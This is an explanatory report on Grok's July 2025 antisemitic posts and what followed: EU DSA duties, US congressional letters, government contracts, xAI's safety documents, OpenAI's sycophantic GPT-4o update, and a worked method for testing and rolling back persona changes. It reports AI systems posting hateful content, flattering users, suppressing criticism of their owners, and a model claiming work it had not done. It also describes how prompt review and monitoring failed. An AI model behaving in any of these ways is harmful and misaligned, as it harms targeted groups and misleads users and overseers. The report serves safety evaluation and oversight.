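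The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the DSA, but not over Grok. It imposed the fine in late 2025 after a two-year investigation, partly because X's blue check marks could mislead users. The Commission approved X's plan for complying with EU rules in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it, and Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in the case.

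### Whether the risk-assessment duty covers a prompt edit

Article 34(1) of the DSA is the most important rule for a change of persona. It requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before deploying functionalities likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. Article 35(1) then requires the platforms to take measures to reduce them. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* lists both articles among those that X will have infringed if the Commission proves its case.

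These duties fall on X as a platform, not on the developer of a model. The Commission took this route because it had no direct leverage over AI systems such as Grok, as heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* explains. The EU's separate law on AI was not yet fully in force.

Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If she is right, the launch of the reply bot in March 2025 probably required an assessment. It is less clear whether an edit to the bot's prompt also requires one, and neither the Commission nor a court seems to have settled this.

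The best argument that a prompt edit requires a new risk assessment is that the rule depends on how much a change affects risk, not on how much code it involves. A reply bot's prompt influences everything it posts, and the New York Times found in a test that a few new lines could reverse Grok's answer to a political question. Allowing a bot to make politically incorrect claims in public is also plainly relevant to hate speech. If edits never counted, a platform could assess a polite bot in March and make it offensive in July without assessing it again.

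X could reply that a "functionality" is a feature, such as a reply bot or an image editor, and that users got no new feature on 6 July. The platform must also judge the likely impact in advance, and "critical" is a high threshold. The bot's calm replies in Poland on the Monday suggest that the new wording alone didn't have a critical impact there. A practical objection is that xAI edited Grok's prompts several times that month, partly to repair faults, and a formal assessment before each edit would have delayed the repairs.

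The European Commission is examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before deploying "Grok's functionalities" with a critical impact on X's risk profile, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). "Functionalities" could mean only the features themselves or also how they behave.

The rule can reasonably be read to exempt an edit that shortens the bot's replies but cover one that loosens the limits on what it may claim to everyone on X. On that reading, the 6 July edit probably needed an assessment. The next night's code update did more damage, but the rule fits it badly because xAI could not assess in advance a change it didn't know it was making. Article 35(1) may be more useful against such accidents, since controls on the text that reaches a public bot are one way to reduce the bot's risks.

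### Letters from Congress

On 10 July, a group of US House members, nearly all Democrats, wrote to Musk with the most detailed questions anyone publicly asked xAI, though the company was not obliged to answer. They wanted the posts taken down, and they asked what xAI had changed, why, and what safeguards it had had in place. Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025) quotes their argument that if Grok produced Nazi ideology so readily once filters were removed, the fault might lie in its training data and weights.

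On 21 July, 14 U.S. senators and two House members from both parties signed a letter asking xAI what tests it ran before an update, whether any covered antisemitism or violence against Jews, and whether the tests had shown any warning signs before the changes of May and July. They also asked what had happened to the prompt review that xAI promised in May. xAI had until 11 August to reply.

The members asked whether xAI planned any version of Grok, such as a "conspiracy" one, for which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug". The next month, Grok's website exposed the prompt for its "crazy conspiracist" persona.

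xAI did give lawmakers an explanation. Particle News' *White House pushes GSA to restore Grok for federal use*, an aggregator's summary, says the company repeated its account of 12 July. That says nothing about testing, and it is unclear whether xAI ever answered the other questions.

### The deal that fell through and came back

Wired, as summarised by Futurism, reported on xAI's dealings with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies. GSA's leaders left a meeting so keen on Grok that their staff asked whether they were sure. The agency added xAI to its long-term purchasing schedule, which would have let other agencies buy Grok through an intermediary. The July posts did not seem to deter the leaders at first.

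But GSA went ahead with partnerships with other leading AI companies and not with xAI, according to heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract*. Two unnamed people told Wired they believed the posts were the reason, FedScoop reports. GSA said only that it applied the same due diligence to every company and that the pace of approvals depended on each provider's readiness and on its own standards. The posts are a likely explanation, but the evidence is what those two people believed.

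The White House soon wanted Grok back. Particle News says that GSA's leaders told staff this, and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 then appeared in the agency's online catalogue through a reseller. In September GSA announced a direct agreement with xAI, which offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents. The offer lasted 18 months, the longest term GSA had agreed under that programme, FedScoop reported. The campaign group Public Citizen objected in *GSA’s Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks* that Grok had a documented record of racist, antisemitic and false output.

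### Grok in the military

The Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI less than a week after the posts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also received contracts. The department said the contracts would broaden its experience with the most advanced AI, according to NBC News' *Warren demands Hegseth detail xAI's access*.

Officials had probably chosen xAI before 8 July, though the timing of the announcement makes them look indifferent. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, cites reports that xAI was a late addition, but that the Defense Department had begun considering it in about March. Officials could still have delayed the announcement until xAI had explained what went wrong, but apparently chose not to.

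Ten House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 18 July to ask whether Musk could alter the government's version of Grok by himself, and whether the department had audited it since the posts. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren also raised the issue of xAI's access to sensitive government data (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025).

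Despite these objections, Hegseth announced early in 2026 that Grok would operate inside the department's network. In a letter of 9 February, members of Congress protested, citing Holocaust denial and racism as well as the sexualised images (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In March Warren asked for a copy of the agreement and for details of the safeguards against leaks of classified data (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). NBC News, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials at several agencies already had doubts about Grok's safety and reliability. In August 2026 the department added Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. The department's AI chief has said that Grok also supports operations on secret and top-secret networks.

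A military version of Grok would not necessarily repeat the July failure, since according to xAI the faulty code served only the reply bot. The House members' question about who can change the product is still relevant, because three changes in 2025 that xAI later called unauthorised or accidental had altered the public bot's behaviour. A customer that depends on Grok would want to know about such a change before its staff noticed odd answers.

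### The commercial cost

The episode seems to have cost xAI little in government sales. The GSA arrangement, priced at 42 cents, was meant to attract agencies as customers rather than to earn revenue, so the delay mainly gave competitors a head start. The much larger military contract went ahead. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned on 9 July, but she gave no reason, and no public evidence links her departure to the posts.

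The effect on private customers is harder to judge, because xAI has not said whether any businesses cancelled or held back. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for the last quarter of 2025, and a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of that year. If the report is accurate, the lost deal and the official complaints had not persuaded xAI to hire many more safety staff.

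## Testing and approving a change of persona

In May 2025 xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change Grok's prompt without review. Seven weeks later, a code update added eleven unwanted instructions to the text that the reply bot's model received. xAI had begun to guard the prompt file, but nobody seems to have been checking the full text that the model received, all of which affects its persona.

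### Two earlier failures and three promises

In February 2025, an employee told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). Igor Babuschkin of xAI said the employee had thought the instruction would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. The employee may have been trying to protect the company, since Grok had told users days earlier that Musk and Trump both deserved the death penalty.

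Babuschkin said the system was working as it should, because xAI left its prompts visible to users and they had spotted the line. But they spotted it only after it had gone live. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat, asked whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review, and evidently at least one person could.

By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone bypassed it. Neowin (2025) reports that at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, a person xAI did not name changed the reply bot's prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political subject. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about other things.

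xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised three improvements. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes them, and The Decoder adds that the monitoring team was to work around the clock.

| Promise in May 2025 | What happened in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Employees cannot change the prompt without review | The deprecated instructions came in through other code, which the review may not have covered |
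| xAI publishes its prompts, so that the public can comment on every change | xAI published the edit of 6 July but not the deprecated instructions |
| A team watches for bad answers that automatic systems miss, day and night | The update took effect at about 11 pm, and xAI noticed the replies the next morning |

The monitoring failure is the hardest to excuse, because the obscene replies in Poland began soon after the update and a night team should have seen some of them within an hour or two. Perhaps xAI had not yet set up the team, or nobody on it read Polish, or its members had no authority to stop the bot.

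In its thread of 12 July, xAI also said that before changing the bot, it normally tested a new model by itself, then connected it to the bot's prompt and tools and tested the whole system, including against the range of users found on X. This is a good design. Either xAI did not run these tests on the code update, or the bot passed them because they were not demanding enough. xAI did not say which, and the two faults need different fixes. It said it had since added monitoring and pre-release checks, but did not describe them.

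A former employee has accused xAI of neglecting safety in the months that followed. Devin Kim, who worked on Grok's post-training, sued in a California state court in June 2026. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, according to The American Bazaar. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that the suit names xAI and SpaceX, and that Kim says he repeatedly warned that Grok could spread discrimination or information about weapons.

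Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). Barrientos's *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns* reports that Kim also claims xAI put speed before safety after the MechaHitler episode and that co-founder Jimmy Ba ignored safety directives. These allegations come from one side of the dispute, and it is unclear how xAI has answered them.

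### What xAI's safety documents cover

In a risk management framework dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the posts, xAI (2025) set numerical limits for releasing a model. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied in fewer than half the cases in MASK, a test that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. xAI set no limit for hate speech and described no procedure for approving a new prompt or persona.

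xAI wrote in the same framework that its models did not show high levels of "concerning propensities", such as deception and sycophancy, in real-world settings. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them against its better judgement. That is a surprising claim so soon after July, when xAI's own explanation had been that the bot reinforced users' leanings.

xAI also presented the bot's public use as a way to find risks early, because people on X can see and criticise the replies. There is something in this, as a private chatbot with the same fault might have gone unnoticed for longer. But it makes testers of people who never agreed to be, including those the bot insults, and it finds a fault only after the bot has posted.

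xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed in August. In it, xAI called instructions in the system prompt its "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception and political bias, and reported that adding them sharply reduced both.

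If the prompt is the main safeguard, editing it changes the safeguard, and test results obtained with the old wording may no longer apply. This is a strong reason to test prompt edits as carefully as new models.

To measure political bias, xAI asked Grok pairs of questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse. Another model compared the tone of the two answers and scored them 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some and 1 for significant bias. The average was 0.36. xAI said such bias could affect public discourse because Grok runs on X, but it reported a result only for the version it sells to developers, not for the reply bot.

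xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a useful precaution. In the developers' version of that model, xAI places a fixed reminder of its safety policy at the start of the system prompt. Separating the safety text from the persona in this way means that someone who rewrites the jokes cannot delete a safeguard by accident. It would not have been enough in July, because the deprecated instructions deleted nothing. They were additions, and according to xAI they led the bot to ignore values that it still had.

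The company's later documents are more thorough, though not about personas. xAI (2026) committed to a full risk assessment at least once a year in a framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. It said it "may" also run smaller evaluations after events such as an updated model, a serious incident, or a new use of the model that materially increases risk. A new persona for a public bot could count as such a use, but the company did not say so and mentioned system prompts only as a safeguard.

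xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 0.93% of harmful requests, tested in six languages, and gave in to a user's confident wrong answer in 0.04% of cases. These are low rates. But a model that refuses to accept a false chemical formula might still adopt the sneering tone of a thread, and the card includes no test of hate speech in such threads or of different personas. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* had included a test of "epistemic bias", which the company left out of the card for Grok 4.6.

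The company also changed how it scores MASK, so that an answer no longer counts as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This is fair when measuring honesty, because playing a role isn't lying. But users may still take a persona's claims seriously, so a company that scores MASK this way also needs a test of how often a persona misleads people.

The card for Grok 4.6 appeared while the company was still planning to add the model to X, so the card's results cannot show how the reply bot would behave with that model. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports on the next version, but it is unclear whether the upgrades include any test of personas.

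### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI made a comparable mistake in April 2025, although it had tested its change much more than xAI had. It updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail. Willison (2025) compared it to a good outage report, except that the fault was a "personality bug".

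The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they apparently weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Grok's deprecated lines similarly caused harm in combination.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests and gave the new version to a small number of users, both with good results. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to weigh against the good results, and it launched the new version. The user trial could not have determined whether the model was sycophantic, because people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them.

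OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a return to the earlier model that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems with personality, deception and similar behavior as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and users seemed happy. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers' judgment, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also concluded that it should not consider any launch small.

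This is better than anything xAI is known to have adopted, because it gives somebody grounds to say no, but it is still a company's description of its own intentions. The public evidence of what companies did in practice in 2026 is patchier. Forkast criticised xAI for launching Grok 4.5 without a model card, which xAI published later. It contrasted the launch with OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which documented the model claiming to have done work it had not done and going beyond what users wanted. An OpenAI spokesperson told Miller, of Fox News, that the company also checks real ChatGPT traffic for political bias and finds it in fewer than 0.01% of responses. It is unclear whether any large developer publishes separate results for each personality that users can choose.

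### A worked example: making a reply bot funnier

Suppose a company runs a public bot that writes a million replies a day, and its staff want drier jokes. They propose adding this line to the system prompt: "Be witty, and don't soften an answer because someone may dislike it."

Developers should first write down what the new prompt line is meant to change and what it must leave alone. In this case, more replies should contain a joke, but the bot's factual answers, refusals and treatment of ethnic and religious groups should stay the same. Without such a statement, people can later defend any surprising result as part of the new character. Someone who did not write the line should approve the statement, and later the results.

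The staff then test the exact text that the model will receive in production. They generate it with the live bot's software, so that it includes the thread, the search results and anything that other code adds, and they run it through the same model and output filter. Pasting the new prompt into a private chat would leave out most of this.

Once the company has approved a version, it can save a copy of all the instructions and have software compare them with the text about to reach the model. If the operator's part differs, the bot does not post. This check would have caught Grok's deprecated instructions at the first reply after the update, even if nobody had understood what they would do. It has to run immediately before the text reaches the model, because checking the prompt file alone would have found nothing wrong.

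Next the staff collect 5,000 ordinary requests, to check that the bot still answers questions properly, and 5,000 hostile threads. The hostile threads matter because users bring such a bot into their arguments, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes. Some of these threads should end with a neutral question and others with a leading one. They should cover several languages and target different groups. In some, the bot should answer repeatedly, so that its earlier replies become part of the thread. The people who write the prompt shouldn't see all the threads, or they may adjust the wording until it passes only the ones they've seen.

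The bot now answers every thread twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The staff also give both versions a set of plainly harmful requests and a set of harmless ones that sound alarming. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests: replies with a joke | 8% | 31% |
| Ordinary requests: hateful replies | 0 of 5,000 | 0 of 5,000 |
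| Hostile threads: hateful replies | 10 of 5,000 | 40 of 5,000 |
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 91% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 3% |

The new line works well on ordinary requests, but in hostile threads it raises the share of hateful replies from 0.2% to 0.8%. The 95% confidence interval for this increase of 0.6 percentage points is roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the company shouldn't release this version.

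Suppose the staff try to keep the jokes by removing only the second half of the line, about not softening answers, and run the tests again. The joke rate falls only slightly, to 29%, and hateful replies fall to 12 of 5,000. That looks almost as good as the old prompt, but with so few hateful replies, the true rate could still be about double the old one. The staff need to test more hostile threads to find out.

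People have to read the replies that an automatic judge flags and a random sample of those it passes, because such judges can flag harmless swearing and miss coded hatred.

### How many clean replies are enough

A clean test never proves that the failure rate is zero. If each reply has a probability *p* of being bad, the chance that *n* independent replies are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives

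*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if a company tests *n* replies and finds no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

The 5,000 clean replies to ordinary requests therefore exclude only rates above about 6 in 10,000. To exclude a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 clean replies. Even then, a bot that writes a million replies a day could post as many as 100 bad ones daily. At 10,000 replies a day, the same limit would allow one. OpenAI's figure for political bias, less than 0.01%, is also a limit of 1 in 10,000, and could still mean many biased answers because ChatGPT gives so many.

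If one of the 30,000 replies is hateful, the upper limit on the rate of hateful replies rises from 1 to about 1.6 in 10,000. The limit also rises if the judge misses some hateful replies. If it detects only 80% of them and misses the rest at random, the limit is 1.25 in 10,000 even when it flags none of the 30,000. If the judge never detects a certain code phrase, the test sets no limit on replies that use it.

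### Why unrepresentative tests break the calculation

The formula assumes that the test replies are a random sample of those the bot will write. Suppose that 1% of real threads are hostile, that the bot posts something hateful in 5% of those, and that it never does so elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is then 5 in 10,000. A company that tests the bot on 30,000 polite questions will find no failures and conclude that it posts at most 100 bad replies a day, when it actually posts 500.

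Running a few threads many times causes a similar error. If the staff generate 100 replies to each of 300 threads, they have 30,000 replies but only 300 situations. If one thread in a thousand contains something that reliably triggers unacceptable replies, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including no such thread, however many times the staff run it. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how much the replies to a given thread vary, but they don't replace testing a wider range of threads.

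The best way to get a representative sample is to generate replies to recent live requests with the new prompt, without posting any. Hostile threads chosen by staff make differences between two prompts easier to see, because failures are more frequent, but they cannot be used to estimate the overall failure rate in production. A company needs both sets and should not combine their results.

A new persona changes what people ask, so even a perfect sample of last week's requests doesn't show what users will ask after the change. On 8 July, for example, Grok's posts attracted users who wanted more posts like them. A bot that fails once in 10,000 requests from people who want facts may fail far more often with people trying to provoke a post they can screenshot. The 3/*n* limit is therefore best read as the most that a test with no failures can establish, and no test before release can replace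 monitoring the bot afterwards.

### Releasing the change and withdrawing it

A staged release limits the damage from failures the tests missed. The company in the example might give the new persona to 1% of threads for a day, or about 10,000 replies. If the true failure rate is 5 in 10,000, the company should expect about five bad replies instead of the 500 it would get from a full release. A full day covers waking hours in every country. The company should assign whole threads to one version or the other, since the new bot's posts would otherwise influence the old bot's answers.

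The staff must write the stopping rule before the release, when nobody is yet defending a launch. Suppose the rule ends the trial after three confirmed hateful replies among the first 10,000, or immediately after one reply that praises genocide or describes an attack on a real person. The three-reply limit would have about an 87% chance of stopping a version that fails an average of 5 times in 10,000 replies. It would also have about an 8% chance of stopping a version that averages only one failure in 10,000, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms.

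Whoever is on duty should be able to stop the bot without knowing the cause or asking a senior manager. xAI has committed to much less. In its 2025 framework, the company said it "may" shut a system down if continued operation would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a "catastrophic event". Antisemitic posts would hardly have met that test. The 2026 version replaced "a catastrophic event" with "a risk", which could cover such posts, but the company still did not commit to a shutdown.

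A rollback has to restore everything that shapes the replies, including the model, the prompt, the search settings and any text that other code adds. Staff should rehearse it before release. OpenAI needed about a day to restore its earlier model, and a company that discovers only in an emergency how long a rollback takes has to leave the faulty version running or switch the service off.

Old versions also carry risks. In Grok's case, an update unintentionally restored deprecated instructions. A company should therefore keep one complete version that it has recently tested, and delete retired instructions from the live system so that no update can restore them. After a rollback, it also needs to keep the bot's bad posts out of the threads the model receives, or the restored version may continue in the same tone.

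### Cost and delay

The tests are cheap compared with training a model. If one reply costs two cents to generate, 30,000 cost $600. If the automatic judge flags 1% of them and a person needs two minutes to read each flagged reply, the review takes ten hours. Writing good hostile threads in many languages takes longer, but the company can reuse them for the next change. The tests would be a greater burden for a small developer, but its bot also writes fewer replies, so it can accept a weaker limit.

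A more serious objection is that testing causes delay, and speed is the main advantage of a prompt edit. OpenAI's edit that Sunday night reduced the harm before the slower rollback, and xAI also used prompt edits to repair Grok 4 in July 2025. Requiring 30,000 test replies before every repair would have left the faults in place for longer.

A company can avoid most of this by treating repairs differently from new personas. Switching the bot off or returning to an approved version should need no test. New emergency wording could go live after an hour of testing on the worst threads and expire after two days unless it passes the full test set. It still needs some check because urgent edits are often careless. The employee who told Grok to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump also believed the instruction would help.

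### Blandness

If a company counts only offensive replies, a bot that never jokes will score best, and each round of testing will make the persona a little duller. xAI could fairly object to such a process, since it set out to build a chatbot that refuses less. A company can avoid this problem by also measuring the qualities it wants to keep. In the example, the staff count jokes and needless refusals as well as hateful replies, so they can see that half of the proposed line produced nearly all of the humour and little of the harm.

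It also helps to let users choose a persona. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A company can keep its rudest personas for adults who choose them in private. Testers will disagree about jokes that depend on being close to unacceptable, so an approved persona for a public account would probably be tamer than Musk wants, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff.

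### Whether published prompts are enough

Publishing prompts is valuable, as Babuschkin argued in February 2025. Outsiders found a line that xAI's staff had missed, and the company removed it. In July they could also read the new instruction permitting Grok to be politically incorrect and connect it with what the bot was posting.

But publishing prompts lets outsiders object only after a change is live, and only to the text that a company chooses to publish. Outsiders did not know about the deprecated instructions, or about the persona prompts that Grok's website later exposed, so they could not object to them.

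Even a complete system prompt would not show how the model was trained. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls publishing system prompts a good start but attributes much of a model's bias to its training data and human feedback. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* notes that xAI's criteria for good and bad answers are not public either, and that changing a chatbot's governing principles can have highly unpredictable effects.

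That unpredictability is the main reason reading a prompt cannot replace testing it. Few people reading an instruction to reflect a post's tone would have guessed that it could contribute to a chatbot praising Hitler. Companies should therefore publish the test results with the prompt, including the number of hostile threads, the failures under the old and new wording, and the model version used. Outsiders could then judge whether the company had looked for the right faults, and repeat the tests if it had not.
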